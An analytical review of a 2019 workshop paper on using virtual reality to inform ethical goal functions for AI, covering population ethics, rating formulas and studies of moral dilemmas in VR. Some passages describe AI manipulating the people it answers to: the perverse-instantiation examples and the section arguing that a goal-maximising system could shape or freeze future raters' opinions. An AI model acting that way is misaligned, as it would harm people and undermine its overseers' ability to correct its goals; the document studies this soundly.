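# "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" (Aliman, Kester and Werkhoven, 2019)

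## The paper and the framework it serves

"XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" is a short workshop paper from December 2019 about how to give artificial intelligence (AI) systems goals that match people's ethical views. XR stands for extended reality, which covers virtual reality (VR), augmented reality (AR) and mixtures of the two. Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester and Peter Werkhoven wrote the paper, and the engineers' association IEEE (2019) published it in the proceedings of its conference on AI and VR in San Diego. The table of contents lists Aliman and Werkhoven under Utrecht University and Kester under TNO Netherlands, an applied research organisation. The paper belongs to a workshop called "Ethics in AR and XR (AIXR)", whose only other paper is a longer one by Aliman and Kester. "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" starts on page 283 and the next paper starts on page 286, so it fills three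 pages at most.

The idea behind the title comes from companion papers that Aliman and Kester wrote in the same year. In this proposal, people experience possible futures in VR or AR before they rate them, and a society then builds the ratings into the explicit goals it gives to AI systems. The motivation for this procedure starts with the difficulty of writing down a goal at all.

### Ethical goal functions and perverse instantiation

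Value alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that adhere to human ethical values. In much of the research, the system learns those values from people's behaviour or feedback. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, prefer that society spell the values out in a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number. When an action has several possible results, the system multiplies the number for each result by its probability, adds up the products and picks the action with the highest sum. An action with a 90 per cent chance of a result worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a result worth −50 scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the system would pick it over an action certain to produce a result worth 3.

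Aliman and Kester call such a function an *ethical goal function* when a society, or a body representing it, writes it to tell AI systems what to pursue. The term goes back at least to a 2018 paper by Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx.

A system that maximises a number will do whatever raises the number, including things its designers never thought to rule out. Fulfilling the letter of a goal in a way its designers would abhor is called perverse instantiation. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), a paper for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), collects several examples. In the best known, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful system told to "make us smile" paralyses human facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles.

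Part of the problem there is that smiles are a poor measure of what people want. Psychologists have better ones, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A paralysed face would score badly on it. But Aliman and Kester think a good criterion is not enough. They change the goal to "make all people flourish", where flourishing means a high level of well-being in the psychologists' sense, and still find two perverse solutions. The system can kill everyone, since then nobody fails to flourish. Or it can carry out a secret genocide until the few uninformed people left in later generations all flourish.

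One could reply that this goal still contains a drafting error, because it requires *all* people to flourish regardless of how many there are. If the goal were the largest total of flourishing instead, an empty world would score zero. That change fixes this example, but maximizing a total has its own notorious problem, which the AGI paper discusses next.

### The perspectival fallacy

Population ethics is the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Aliman and Kester ask the reader to choose between two policies. One leads to population A, about 10 billion people with very high welfare, and the other to population Z, about 10,000 billion people whose welfare is positive but barely acceptable. Most people rank A above Z.

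Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, can easily rank Z above A instead. The AGI paper gives no welfare levels, so this example uses invented values of 100 for each person in A and 1 for each person in Z. A's total is 10 billion × 100 = 1,000 billion, and Z's is 10,000 billion × 1 = 10,000 billion, which is ten times as large. Z's total would still be larger at any welfare level above 0.1 per person, because Z has a thousand times as many people. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this result the repugnant conclusion.

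Aliman and Kester's diagnosis centers on the word "repugnant". The people who wrote the function scored the two populations as remote observers, counting only the welfare of the people who would live in them. They then recoiled from the resulting ranking, but the function doesn't represent that reaction, which is part of their own present state of mind. Aliman and Kester call this mistake the *perspectival fallacy of utility assignment*, which means scoring outcomes from a detached position while ignoring how the scenario affects the people doing the scoring. The same diagnosis applies to the secret genocide. Nearly everyone alive today would hate it, but the function measures only how well the survivors' descendants do.

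To show how much depends on the standpoint, they also consider raters who already live in a population like Z, which they label Z₀. These raters might find a policy that leads to A the repugnant one, since going from 10,000 billion people to 10 billion, a loss of 999 in every 1,000, could mean a dying out or a genocide.

The example shows that people judge how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome. It is weaker as a reply to Parfit. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* quotes him as saying that the larger population would be better "if other things are equal", and they are not equal if reaching one of the populations involves a genocide. A total utilitarian can also count the suffering and lost years of the people who die. The Z₀ story does not bear on the philosophical puzzle, because the puzzle compares two populations with no massacre attached to either.

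### What augmented utilitarianism adds

Augmented utilitarianism (AU) is Aliman and Kester's framework for building ethical goal functions that avoid the fallacy. They present it as classical utilitarianism with five additions.

They begin with a *scientific grounding of utility*. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, judged an action by its tendency to increase or reduce happiness. AU keeps the form of that principle but replaces happiness with whatever measurable goal a society chooses. The AGI paper uses well-being as its working example, partly because the United Nations' development goals already reflect it.

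*Mental-state-dependency* is the most important addition. Utility must depend on the state of mind of the perceiver, the person who experiences or imagines a scenario and judges it. The perceiver rates the whole course of events, from the starting state through the action to the outcome. Aliman and Kester cite economic research on "procedural utility", which found that people value how a result comes about as well as the result. They also cite the Moral Machine experiment, a study of dilemmas with self-driving cars that found large differences between cultures.

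In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester give an engineering reason for this from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Under Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A function meant to respect human moral intuitions must therefore model them, including the feeling that, on Aliman and Kester's reading of the neuroscience, is part of every moral judgement. If the function leaves feeling out, an attacker can look for cases that it scores as acceptable but most people find abhorrent.

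XR is proposed for the *debiasing of utility assignment*. People are bad at predicting their own reactions to future situations, and a simulated experience might correct their predictions. *Self-reflexivity* means that a society using the framework revises its ethical goal functions at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, and may even replace the final goal as opinions and science change. Aliman and Kester call this cycle a socio-technological feedback loop.

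What remains is the *amalgamation of diverse perspectives*, the claim that AU takes in what rival ethical traditions each look at separately. The AGI paper sets this out in a table, which marks the elements on which each framework bases a decision:

| Framework | Agent | Action | Outcome | Experiencer | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | x | | | | |
| Deontological ethics | | x | | | |
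| Consequentialist ethics | | | x | | |
| Augmented utilitarianism | x | x | x | x | x |

The AGI paper calls the perceiver the "experiencer". Virtue ethics focuses on the character of the agent, and deontological ethics on whether the action itself is permissible. The table is coarse, since few deontologists ignore outcomes altogether and a virtuous agent presumably cares about them. Its main use is to show what a goal function needs as input. A function defined only on outcomes must give the same score to two courses of events with the same outcome, however differently people feel about them.

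### A non-normative utilitarianism

Aliman and Kester describe AU as a way for a society to find out what it should want an agent to do *if* it wants to maximise expected utility, with the society itself choosing what counts as utility. Despite the name, they insist that AU is not a moral theory, unlike classical utilitarianism, which is a normative theory of what people ought to do. They trace the need for AU to a technical requirement, the meaningful control of AI systems that run on a utility function.

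Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, make the same point in the vocabulary of ethics. AU is descriptive, meaning it works from how people actually judge, and they warn against confusing it with normative utilitarianism. The name includes "utilitarianism" because they started by asking whether mathematical utility functions must always fail, or whether functions defined on something richer than a snapshot of the world could succeed.

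The disclaimer holds for the content of the goals, but less well for the process for setting them. Somebody must decide whose ratings count and how much weight each gets, which are ordinary moral and political questions. The AGI paper also claims that a society using AU will undergo "ethical enhancement", but it is hard to see how anyone could use a purely descriptive framework to distinguish an enhancement from a mere change.

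### Does the framework escape Arrhenius's theorem?

A society cannot easily escape the repugnant conclusion by replacing total utilitarianism with another formula. A population axiology ranks populations by how good they are, and a welfarist one does so based only on people's welfare. Arrhenius (2000) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that any welfarist axiology that satisfies three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Hyde disputes the theorem in *Rejection of the Impossibility Theorem for Theory X* but gives a compact version of it, in which no welfarist axiology can satisfy a dominance principle, an addition principle and "non-anti-egalitarianism" and still avoid the repugnant conclusion.

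An older argument of Parfit's, simpler than Arrhenius's proof, shows how conditions of this sort conflict. It starts with population A from above, 10 billion people at welfare 100, and adds 9,990 billion people at 0.8, whose lives are worth living and who harm nobody. It seems odd to say that this addition makes the world worse. The result, A+, has a total of 1,000 billion + 7,992 billion = 8,992 billion and an average of about 0.9. In Z, the same number of people as in A+ all live at 1. Z has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality, so it seems better than A+. But if A+ is no worse than A, and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A, which nearly everyone wanted to deny.

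The result matters for AI because a utility function is the kind of complete ranking that the theorem challenges. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense, and proposed building uncertainty into the objectives instead. Aliman and Kester discussed the theorems with Eckersley and reached a different conclusion. In the abstract of *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, they accept that the theorems are sound but deny that they count against ethical goal functions. The AGI paper states flatly that this type of theorem does not apply to rankings that account for the mental states of the people making them.

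The claim is correct in a narrow sense. A ranking that depends on the action and on the perceiver's feelings uses more than welfare, so it is not welfarist, and a theorem about welfarist axiologies does not cover it. But a theory does not escape the impossibility results merely by considering more than outcomes. Arrhenius closed the 2000 paper by discussing how to extend the theorem to axiologies that include values besides welfare, and Arrhenius (2009) proved impossibility results for moralities as well as axiologies. Accepting the repugnant conclusion does not help either, since *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid it with a logically weaker and more intuitive one and still derives a contradiction. The AGI paper itself says in a footnote that the impossibility also extends to non-consequentialist frameworks such as deontological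 ethics.

The same problem can arise with a single perceiver. Someone might rate three policies from the same starting point and feel that A+ is no worse than A, that Z is better than A+, and that Z is worse than A. AU requires a number for each policy, but no three numbers can match all three feelings. The function therefore has to override one of the feelings it was meant to record faithfully.

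AU has one way to avoid the contradiction, because it scores transitions. A society living in A can rate a direct move to Z as terrible while a society living in A+ rates a move to Z as an improvement, and the two scores are consistent because they apply to different transitions. But the outcome then depends on the route. A society that adds the extra people first and equalises afterwards will approve of both steps and end up with the population it would have refused to choose directly.

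AU seems to replace the philosophers' question of which population is better with the question of which one the current raters favour. Answering the second question doesn't answer the first. The Z₀ example shows this, because the verdict changes with the raters even though A and Z stay the same.

Aliman and Kester's best reply is that they never set out to answer the first question. In *Moral programming*, they distinguish between what people think they ought to do and what they want an AI to do in practice, and AU serves the second. They add that anyone's moral view could be wrong, so the function must stay open to revision. They also accept Eckersley's uncertain objectives as another way around the theorems.

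This is a reasonable position for controlling a machine. Engineers cannot wait for philosophers to agree on population ethics, and a function that reflects what people can live with is safer than one that horrifies them. But it leaves people who do not exist yet exposed. The inhabitants of Z submit no ratings, so the function includes their welfare only as far as present people happen to care about it.

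## How immersive experience would inform an ethical goal function

Aliman and Kester want people to experience a future before rating it because they distrust the two easier methods, observing what people choose and asking them to imagine what they would like. Their argument in the AGI paper uses several kinds of utility that Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin discussed in a 1997 article.

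*Decision utility* is the value an observer infers from someone's choices. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an experience is for the person who has it, and it is made up of *instant utility*, how pleasant or unpleasant each moment feels. *Predicted utility* is what a person believes the experienced utility of some future will be. Suppose a woman buys a house with a large garden an hour's drive from her work. The purchase implies a high decision utility, and her predicted utility is also high, because when she signs she expects to be happy there. Each moment in traffic or in the garden then has its own instant utility, and over a year these moments may add up to much less experienced utility than she predicted.

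If people always chose what was best for their own well-being, records of their choices would be enough to build a goal function. Aliman and Kester doubt that they do, because human decisions have many known biases. Predicted utility takes the person's own point of view, but it relies on the poor forecasts that XR is meant to correct. Instant utility would avoid the forecast, but nobody can measure how a person feels during an event that has not happened. Aliman and Kester therefore propose having people experience the event in VR or AR and estimating how they feel during it. *Transformative AI Governance*, their 2019 article on preemptive simulations, calls the result "artificially simulated future instant utility".

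The argument gives good reasons to doubt choices and forecasts, but less reason to trust a simulation, since ten minutes of virtual traffic leave out the tiredness of the two-hundredth commute. "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" also does not address a difficulty with "debiasing". The house buyer's later experience can show that her forecast was wrong. But a moral rating of how a car treats a stranger is not a forecast of the rater's own pleasure, so no later feeling can prove it biased. If someone is more upset after a simulation than before it, we need a separate argument to show that the second reaction deserves more weight.

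### From a scenario to a rating

*Facing Immersive "Post-Truth" in AIVR?* (Aliman and Kester, 2020) cites "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" and the longer paper from the same workshop, *Extending Socio-Technological Reality for Ethics in Artificial Intelligent Systems*, for the idea that VR offers a "counterfactual experiential testbed for ethics", where people can live through events that have not happened. The other companion papers describe the steps around the testbed.

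The procedure starts with a scenario, a whole course of events that *Requisite Variety* calls a transition. Aliman and Kester do not say who picks the scenarios or by what rule. Somebody then has to simulate the whole transition, so that raters experience the action as well as its result. Films and immersive audio stories would do at first, with VR and AR to follow. Aliman and Kester compare this to "policy-by-simulation", an AI-aided method from *Telling Autonomous Systems What to Do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, 2018). They suggest using that method before anyone deploys an advanced system with an ethical goal function.

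Members of the public, or people representing them, then go through the simulation, and each gives the transition a numerical score. Alternatively, researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant it feels from moment to moment, though neither *Requisite Variety* nor the AGI paper names an instrument for this. Once the evaluations are combined into a single function, engineers give it to the AI system, and society repeats the process at regular intervals. *Moral programming* makes this handover conditional on a design that keeps the system's goals separate from how it solves problems, so that the people who set the goals and the manufacturers can each answer for their own part.

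### The formula

*Requisite Variety* gives a formula for the rating step:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Here x is the perceiver, s the starting state, a the action and s′ the resulting state. Bₓ stands for signals from the perceiver's body, which reach consciousness as a feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less agitated. Eₓ stands for what the perceiver senses from outside the body, and Pₓ for memories and past experience. The function mₓ gives the state of mind that all this produces when the perceiver considers the transition, and vₓ turns that state of mind into a number, the utility Uₓ.

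Classical utilitarianism, as Aliman and Kester write it, scores only the outcome, U(s′), and ignores the starting state, the action and the perceiver. Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, define some functions on outcomes and others on whole transitions. Aliman and Kester argue that designers of ethical functions for critical applications can no longer choose freely between the two. They draw on the theory of dyadic morality by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, which holds that people find an act more immoral the more they perceive an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. A function that scores only the outcome leaves out the agent's intention and the perceiver.

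The formula is more useful for identifying what a rating depends on than for calculating one. The hard part is vₓ, which Aliman and Kester describe only as a scientifically determined transformation that the perceiver chooses, leaving its type undefined. They also assume, for simplicity, that Bₓ, Pₓ and Eₓ stay constant while someone assigns ratings. That assumption fits poorly with VR. A convincing near-collision quickens a person's heartbeat and then becomes one of their memories, so they rate the second scenario in a slightly different state from the first. Shuffling the order of the scenarios would spread this effect evenly without removing it.

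### Two ways past a cyclist

An invented example shows what the formula adds. A self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, some distance from a red light. Under the *pass* policy, the car overtakes at speed, half a metre from the cyclist, and then waits at the light. Under the *follow* policy, it stays behind the cyclist until the road widens, then overtakes and still reaches the light before it turns green. Either way, the passenger gets home at the same time and nobody is hurt. A function U(s′) based on arrival times and injuries must give both policies the same score.

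Ines, Tom and Ruth rate both policies from −10 to 10, first after reading a description and then after riding the bicycle in a VR simulation.

| Perceiver | Pass, after reading | Follow, after reading | Pass, after VR | Follow, after VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 3 | 4 | −8 | 5 |
| Tom | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ruth | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 14 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

A car once knocked Ines off her bicycle, and in the simulation a car speeds past her elbow. In the formula, her Pₓ differs from the others', and the headset has changed her Eₓ and Bₓ. Tom and Ruth also find the close pass unpleasant, but they still find the idea of driving slowly behind a bicycle worse.

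After the reading, pass leads follow 14 to 10 in total ratings and two to one in a vote. After the simulation, follow leads 11 to 1 in total ratings, but pass still wins the vote two to one. Most of the reversal in the totals comes from Ines, whose rating of pass fell by 11 points.

The choice of policy for the car depends on whether a point on Ines's scale means as much as a point on Tom's. Adding the ratings assumes that it does. Organisers who doubt this could rescale each person's ratings so that that person's less preferred policy gets 0 and the other gets 1. With only two options, this turns the sum into a vote, which Pass wins by 2 to 1. But it also discards the strength of Ines's reaction, which the simulation brought out.

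Aliman and Kester respond to the problem of disagreement by arguing that people don't need to share preferences, only to agree on which factors may count, how to combine the ratings and how to judge whether the finished function works. That is less to agree on, but anyone who has seen the table knows that adding the ratings helps Ines and voting helps Tom, so the argument about cars is likely to become an argument about method. *Moral programming* suggests an alternative for small-scale systems, where each user could set their own moral parameters. This suits a personal assistant better than a car, since Tom's settings would decide how close his car comes to Ines.

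### An approximation for a whole society

Three people can rate two policies in an afternoon, but Aliman and Kester concede that the method would not scale to all the transitions an AI system might bring about. In the practical version, people weigh measurable factors instead of rating transitions one at a time. For a given domain such as driving, a society first agrees on how it will judge the finished function, for example by tracking public satisfaction with the AI systems over time. It then agrees on a pool of factors, which may be emotional, cultural, political or legal. Each person picks factors from the pool and decides how much each one matters, and a sum over everyone gives the societal function:

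U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is a cluster of related factors. The preference function fᵢⁿ describes how person n's liking changes with those factors, and wᵢⁿ is the weight person n gives the cluster. Each person's weights add to 1. A concave preference function, which rises steeply and then flattens, would describe someone who thinks the first half-metre of extra room for a cyclist matters more than the next. Legal rules can be added separately, as limits on what the system may do.

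In the cyclist example, the factors might be passing distance and steady progress. Suppose everyone's preference functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, give pass 0.2 for distance and 0.9 for progress, and give follow 1.0 and 0.4. Ines weights distance at 0.8 and progress at 0.2, so pass is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 to her and follow is worth 0.88. Tom and Ruth both weight distance at 0.3 and progress at 0.7, so pass is worth 0.69 to each of them and follow is worth 0.58. The totals are 1.72 for pass and 2.04 for follow, so the car follows.

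Aliman and Kester liken this to a vote that each person distributes over the factors. The comparison holds only if everyone's preference functions have the same range, which the formula does not require. If Tom's values ran from 0 to 10 while the others' ran from 0 to 1, he would have ten times the influence, and pass would win by 7.93 to 7.26. Aliman and Kester also allow a panel of experts, for instance from the legislature, to write the function for everyone. That would be quicker, but the panel would have to guess Ines's weights.

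Anything outside the pool has no effect on the score. If the pool leaves out horn use, a car that gives a cyclist a wide gap but sounds its horn all the way past scores as well as a silent one. Aliman and Kester propose adding more relevant knowledge to the function, following the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law that "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a controller needs at least as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance. But the pool can never be complete because, as they acknowledge in *Moral programming*, a model fixed in advance cannot contain the new options that people invent when they face a moral decision.

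### Immersion as a test

Immersive experience plays no part in this second formula, because people can state their weights without experiencing anything. It returns before deployment, when people go through selected simulations of future events and researchers estimate the sum of their feelings:

Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt, from t₀ to T

Iₙ(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant person n feels at time t, and the integral adds this up from the start of the simulation, t₀, to its end, T. In the simple version in *Requisite Variety*, XR helps people produce the ratings. In the practical version, they use it to test a function they have already written.

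The measure has two weaknesses that Aliman and Kester do not discuss. First, it depends on how long the simulation lasts. Suppose Ines feels −0.8 during the five seconds of the close pass and 0.1 during the fifteen seconds around it, for a total of −4 + 1.5 = −2.5. Another thirty seconds of pleasant cycling at 0.1 would add 3 and make the total positive, although the car comes just as close. Second, the measure records comfort, which is different from moral approval. Watching a paramedic set a broken leg is unpleasant, but hardly anyone thinks the paramedic should stop.

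After deployment, society checks the function against the measure it chose at the start and revises it in the next round. Aliman and Kester set no threshold at which a bad result, before or after deployment, should stop the system. Revising in regular rounds may also be too slow. In *Moral programming* they cite a 1960 example from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, in which the owner of an automated bottle factory discovers six months too late that it has been making bottles nobody will buy.

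### Ratings of short clips

*XR for Augmented Utilitarianism* cites a precedent for rating whole courses of events, the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Paul Christiano and colleagues. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. AI companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

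People judge actions as well as end states in both ratings and comparisons, but only ratings record how much they prefer one option to another. Ines prefers "follow" to "pass" both before and after the simulation, so a single comparison would give the same answer each time. Her ratings show that the gap grew from one point to thirteen. Unlike comparisons, however, ratings need a common scale.

The methods also handle unrated cases differently. Christiano's team left them to a learned model, which can pick up on things nobody thought to list, such as the horn, if they appear in the clips, but the basis for its ratings is hard to inspect. A citizen could read and dispute Aliman and Kester's explicit function, which is built from existing research on moral judgement. In the AGI paper, they recommend publishing such functions, partly for transparency.

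### Influence on the raters

The designers of a simulation can change the ratings without including anything false. Ines, Tom and Ruth rode the bicycle in the simulation. If they had been in the passenger seat instead, they would have seen a cyclist pass the window, and Ines might not have given a rating as low as −8. Both viewpoints show the same event, and Aliman and Kester give no rule for choosing between them. A society could show every rater both viewpoints, or publish the simulations along with the goal function so that outsiders could check them.

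In their 2020 paper on malicious fake worlds in VR, Aliman and Kester warn that such experiences could implant false memories. They advise people to doubt their gut reactions more, perhaps using a display that shows how agitated their bodies are. This advice makes sense for fake news but is awkward for augmented utilitarianism, which treats people's reactions inside a simulation as evidence of what they value.

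The AI system itself could also influence the raters. Suppose its goal function rewards public satisfaction, and a fleet of cars passes cyclists a little closer every year. Some cyclists get used to it and others give up cycling, so the next panel has fewer people like Ines on it and reports higher satisfaction. Aliman and Kester worry about attackers who tamper with the goal function, and *Requisite Variety* suggests a blockchain as protection. That would secure the function, but it wouldn't stop the system from influencing the people whose opinions go into the next version.

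One partial answer is to score the system only by the current function, excluding future ratings. The system would then gain nothing directly from making future raters easier to please. But a revised function might lead it to act in ways that score badly under the current one, so a capable maximiser would have a reason to keep people's opinions from changing.

Aliman and Kester welcome some influence on moral opinion. They propose well-being as the high-level goal partly because people who all live well would have more similar experiences, which might make their moral judgements converge. This convergence would look much like the change in the cycling example, where the ratings improve because the objectors have adapted or left. Using the same simulations to compare the panel with people who have not lived alongside the system would help to distinguish the two.

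## Whether virtual reality gives better evidence of moral judgment

Aliman, Kester and Werkhoven's case for simulation combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that immersion changes people's moral judgments. If it didn't, a questionnaire would work as well and cost less. The second is that the changed judgments are less biased than the originals. The third is that people react in the simulation as they would if the event were real. Psychologists have often tested whether immersion changes judgments, but they have tested its effect on bias only indirectly and have hardly ever compared simulated moral dilemmas with real events.

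Most of the experiments use the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. When people read these dilemmas, most say they would pull the lever but not push the man. Researchers call sacrificing one person to save five the "utilitarian" choice, though people may make it for reasons that have little to do with utilitarianism.

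### Does immersion change moral judgments?

For *Would you do it?* (2020), Niforatos, Palma and colleagues ran two studies at a Czech university with 30 people each, half of them women and nearly all students. Everyone faced the same dilemmas on paper and in a VR headset, and the researchers varied which came first.

In the trolley study, six virtual people walked past the participant and onto the tracks, five into a canyon and one along a cliff ledge. Participants pulled a virtual lever with a hand gesture, or answered yes or no on paper. The person on the ledge changed from one scenario to the next:

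| Person alone on the side track | Pulled the lever, paper | Pulled the lever, VR |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 40% | 50% |
| Woman | 80% | 90% |
| Man | 93.3% | 90% |
| Soldier | 90% | 90% |
| Injured man | 80% | 90% |
| All scenarios | 76.7% | 82% |

The overall rise is statistically significant (χ² = 5.33, p < .05) but small, at eight more pulls of the lever across 150 decisions in each condition. The test statistic implies that only 12 decisions changed, ten towards pulling and two away from it. The test treats the 150 decisions as independent, although each person made five of them.

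The other 30 people played an interrogator who had to find out where a prisoner had hidden several bombs. They could leave, imprison or kill the prisoner, or use psychological torture, waterboarding, physical torture or a mixture of methods. The four storylines involved the "mad bomber", his innocent wife, a "madder bomber" (the same man after he had escaped and plotted another attack) and an android.

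Physical torture rose from 2.1 per cent of choices on paper to 7.5 per cent in VR, and mixed methods rose from 0.8 to 8.8 per cent, while psychological torture fell from 17.9 to 11.3 per cent. These percentages seem to be shares of all choices across both conditions, because the separate figures for men and women average 1.7 per cent for mixed methods on paper and 17.5 per cent in VR. If so, the rates within each condition are about twice as high. The largest change came with the madder bomber, for whom nobody chose physical torture on paper and 3.3 per cent chose mixed methods, compared with 33 and 36.6 per cent in VR.

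Other experiments found larger effects on the trolley problem. In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people the same dilemmas as text and in a virtual environment on a desktop screen. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, reports the rates of utilitarian choice as 76 per cent in text and 95 per cent in VR. The gap was wider among people who read the text first, while those who started in VR tended to stick to their choices.

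The footbridge dilemma shows a larger gap between VR and text. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) assigned 20 people to a VR version and 20 to a written one. In VR, 70 per cent pushed the man. Among the readers, 20 per cent called pushing him acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it. In a second study with different participants, 63.3 per cent pushed him in VR and 10 per cent endorsed pushing him in text.

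However, the groups differed in more than the medium. In the headset, a voice suggested pushing the man and told participants to do it now if they were going to, while the people on the tracks shouted for help. The readers answered questions about the footbridge mixed in with nine other dilemmas. The experiment therefore compares a prompted action with an answer to a question. Pucci and Gagliardi also describe a 2023 follow-up by Maćkiewicz and colleagues, who revised both the simulation and the questionnaire. A little over half still pushed in VR, while 18 to 27 per cent endorsed pushing in text, so the effect looks real. Its cause is unclear. Making the deaths of the five even more vivid did not shift the choices, although many researchers had supposed that VR works by making those deaths more vivid.

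It may also be limited to certain dilemmas. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), participants drove towards two obstacles, either people or animals, and chose which to spare. In the first study, 85 participants used either a headset or a desktop screen, and each saw 20 choices as a 3D road scene and 20 as text. In the second, 93 participants all wore headsets and had either about four seconds or less than two to decide. The format made little difference, except that participants valued elderly people more highly in the 3D scenes of the second study. This might be because some participants had trouble telling elderly figures from younger adults.

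Sütfeld and colleagues point out that participants in their dilemmas mostly choose whom to spare, whereas in the footbridge dilemma a rule against killing conflicts directly with saving more lives. Perhaps immersion matters more when participants have to do something that feels forbidden. But the comparison of headset and desktop was inconclusive on the victims' age, so it does not rule out that immersion affects how participants weigh age.

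The newest experiment is closer to what Aliman and Kester need, because participants rated whole courses of events in ordinary traffic. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, showed 457 professional ethicists short scenes as either text or desktop video. In one, a mother driving her child to school approaches a yellow light. She is either caring or abusive, she stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision. The ethicists rated how acceptable her conduct was, from 1 to 10. Across this scene and another about a man taking a cat to the vet, the format changed the weight of every factor:

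| Change in the scene | Effect on the rating, text | Effect on the rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Obeying the traffic rule instead of breaking it | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

A goal function fitted to the text ratings would reward running the light, while one fitted to the video ratings would penalise it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation, but they could not test this, and the result contradicts an earlier study with similar written scenes. The videos were also not immersive. A second study showed 146 students similar scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen, but had no text group for comparison. Still, Aliman and Kester propose starting with films, and in the first study even ordinary video changed which conduct the raters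 preferred.

### Are the changed judgments less biased?

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard that it fails to meet. Niforatos and colleagues use "bias" for sparing the child and for seeking retribution, which depart from simply saving the most lives or getting the information. They conclude that VR amplifies both biases.

The figures in "XR for Augmented Utilitarianism" do not show that VR strengthened the preference for sparing the child. Participants pulled the lever when the child was on the side track 50 per cent of the time in VR and 40 per cent on paper, a difference that was not significant. The gap between the child and the average of the other four people on the side track also shrank, from about 46 points on paper to 40 in VR. Participants still spared the child far more often than anyone else in both conditions.

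The evidence on retribution is stronger, because the shift to physical torture was largest for the man who had escaped and reoffended. But a wish to punish cannot explain why mixed methods rose from 0 to 13.3 per cent in the case of the bomber's innocent wife. The virtual interrogation room had a table of sharp instruments, and Niforatos and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have tried several methods out of curiosity. That would be a serious problem for a society collecting ratings, because it would record curiosity about the equipment as a moral view.

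The paper nevertheless suggests that AI systems could be trained on decisions people make in VR, since people rarely face trolley-style dilemmas in daily life. It recommends adapting the preference for children to the local culture, taking gender into account, and detecting and ideally removing the desire for retribution. This advice is hard to reconcile with the hope that immersion itself will remove bias. To remove retribution from the VR data, engineers need a standard that the simulation does not supply, and someone also has to justify keeping the preference for children.

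Sütfeld and colleagues' results can be compared with a standard already set by a German government ethics commission, which had ruled out age and gender as grounds for an automated car's choice of victim. Across all the formats, participants saved children in about 90 per cent of cases, elderly people in about 10 per cent and women in about 60 per cent. Immersion did not remove these preferences. Extreme time pressure weakened the age preference, but probably because people made more mistakes.

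Mistakes complicate other results too. Terbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, asked people to explain their choices in a footbridge dilemma. The VR group mentioned the consequences for the people involved more often than the paper group, which seemed an improvement, but some of them also attributed their choice to error or impulse, which nobody in the paper group did. In a driving-simulator experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, drivers had two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. Even when the other lane was empty, only 62.5 per cent managed it. The rest probably made a mistake rather than preferring to hit five people.

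Empathy might still improve moral judgments without removing any of the listed biases. The AGI paper cites an experiment by van Loon and colleagues (2018), in which 180 people either experienced a day in someone's life in VR or did something neutral in a virtual environment. Afterwards they played economic games for real money with a partner. Participants became more inclined to take their partner's perspective only if the partner was the person whose day they had experienced, and their behaviour in the games did not change. This suggests that panel members rating car behaviour could understand a cyclist better after riding as that cyclist, but not understand a pedestrian further down the road any better. Choosing whose experience to simulate could then introduce a new bias.

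### Would people react the same way to the real event?

In a 2023 podcast interview with Kent Bye, *VR Renaissance in Moral Psychology, Perspectival Thought Experiments in Philosophy*, the philosopher Erick Ramirez argued that imagination is a poor guide to what people would do. Some features of a situation, such as time pressure or the expression on a face, affect people without their noticing. VR can impose time pressure, which readers can think about but don't feel while sitting with a sheet of paper.

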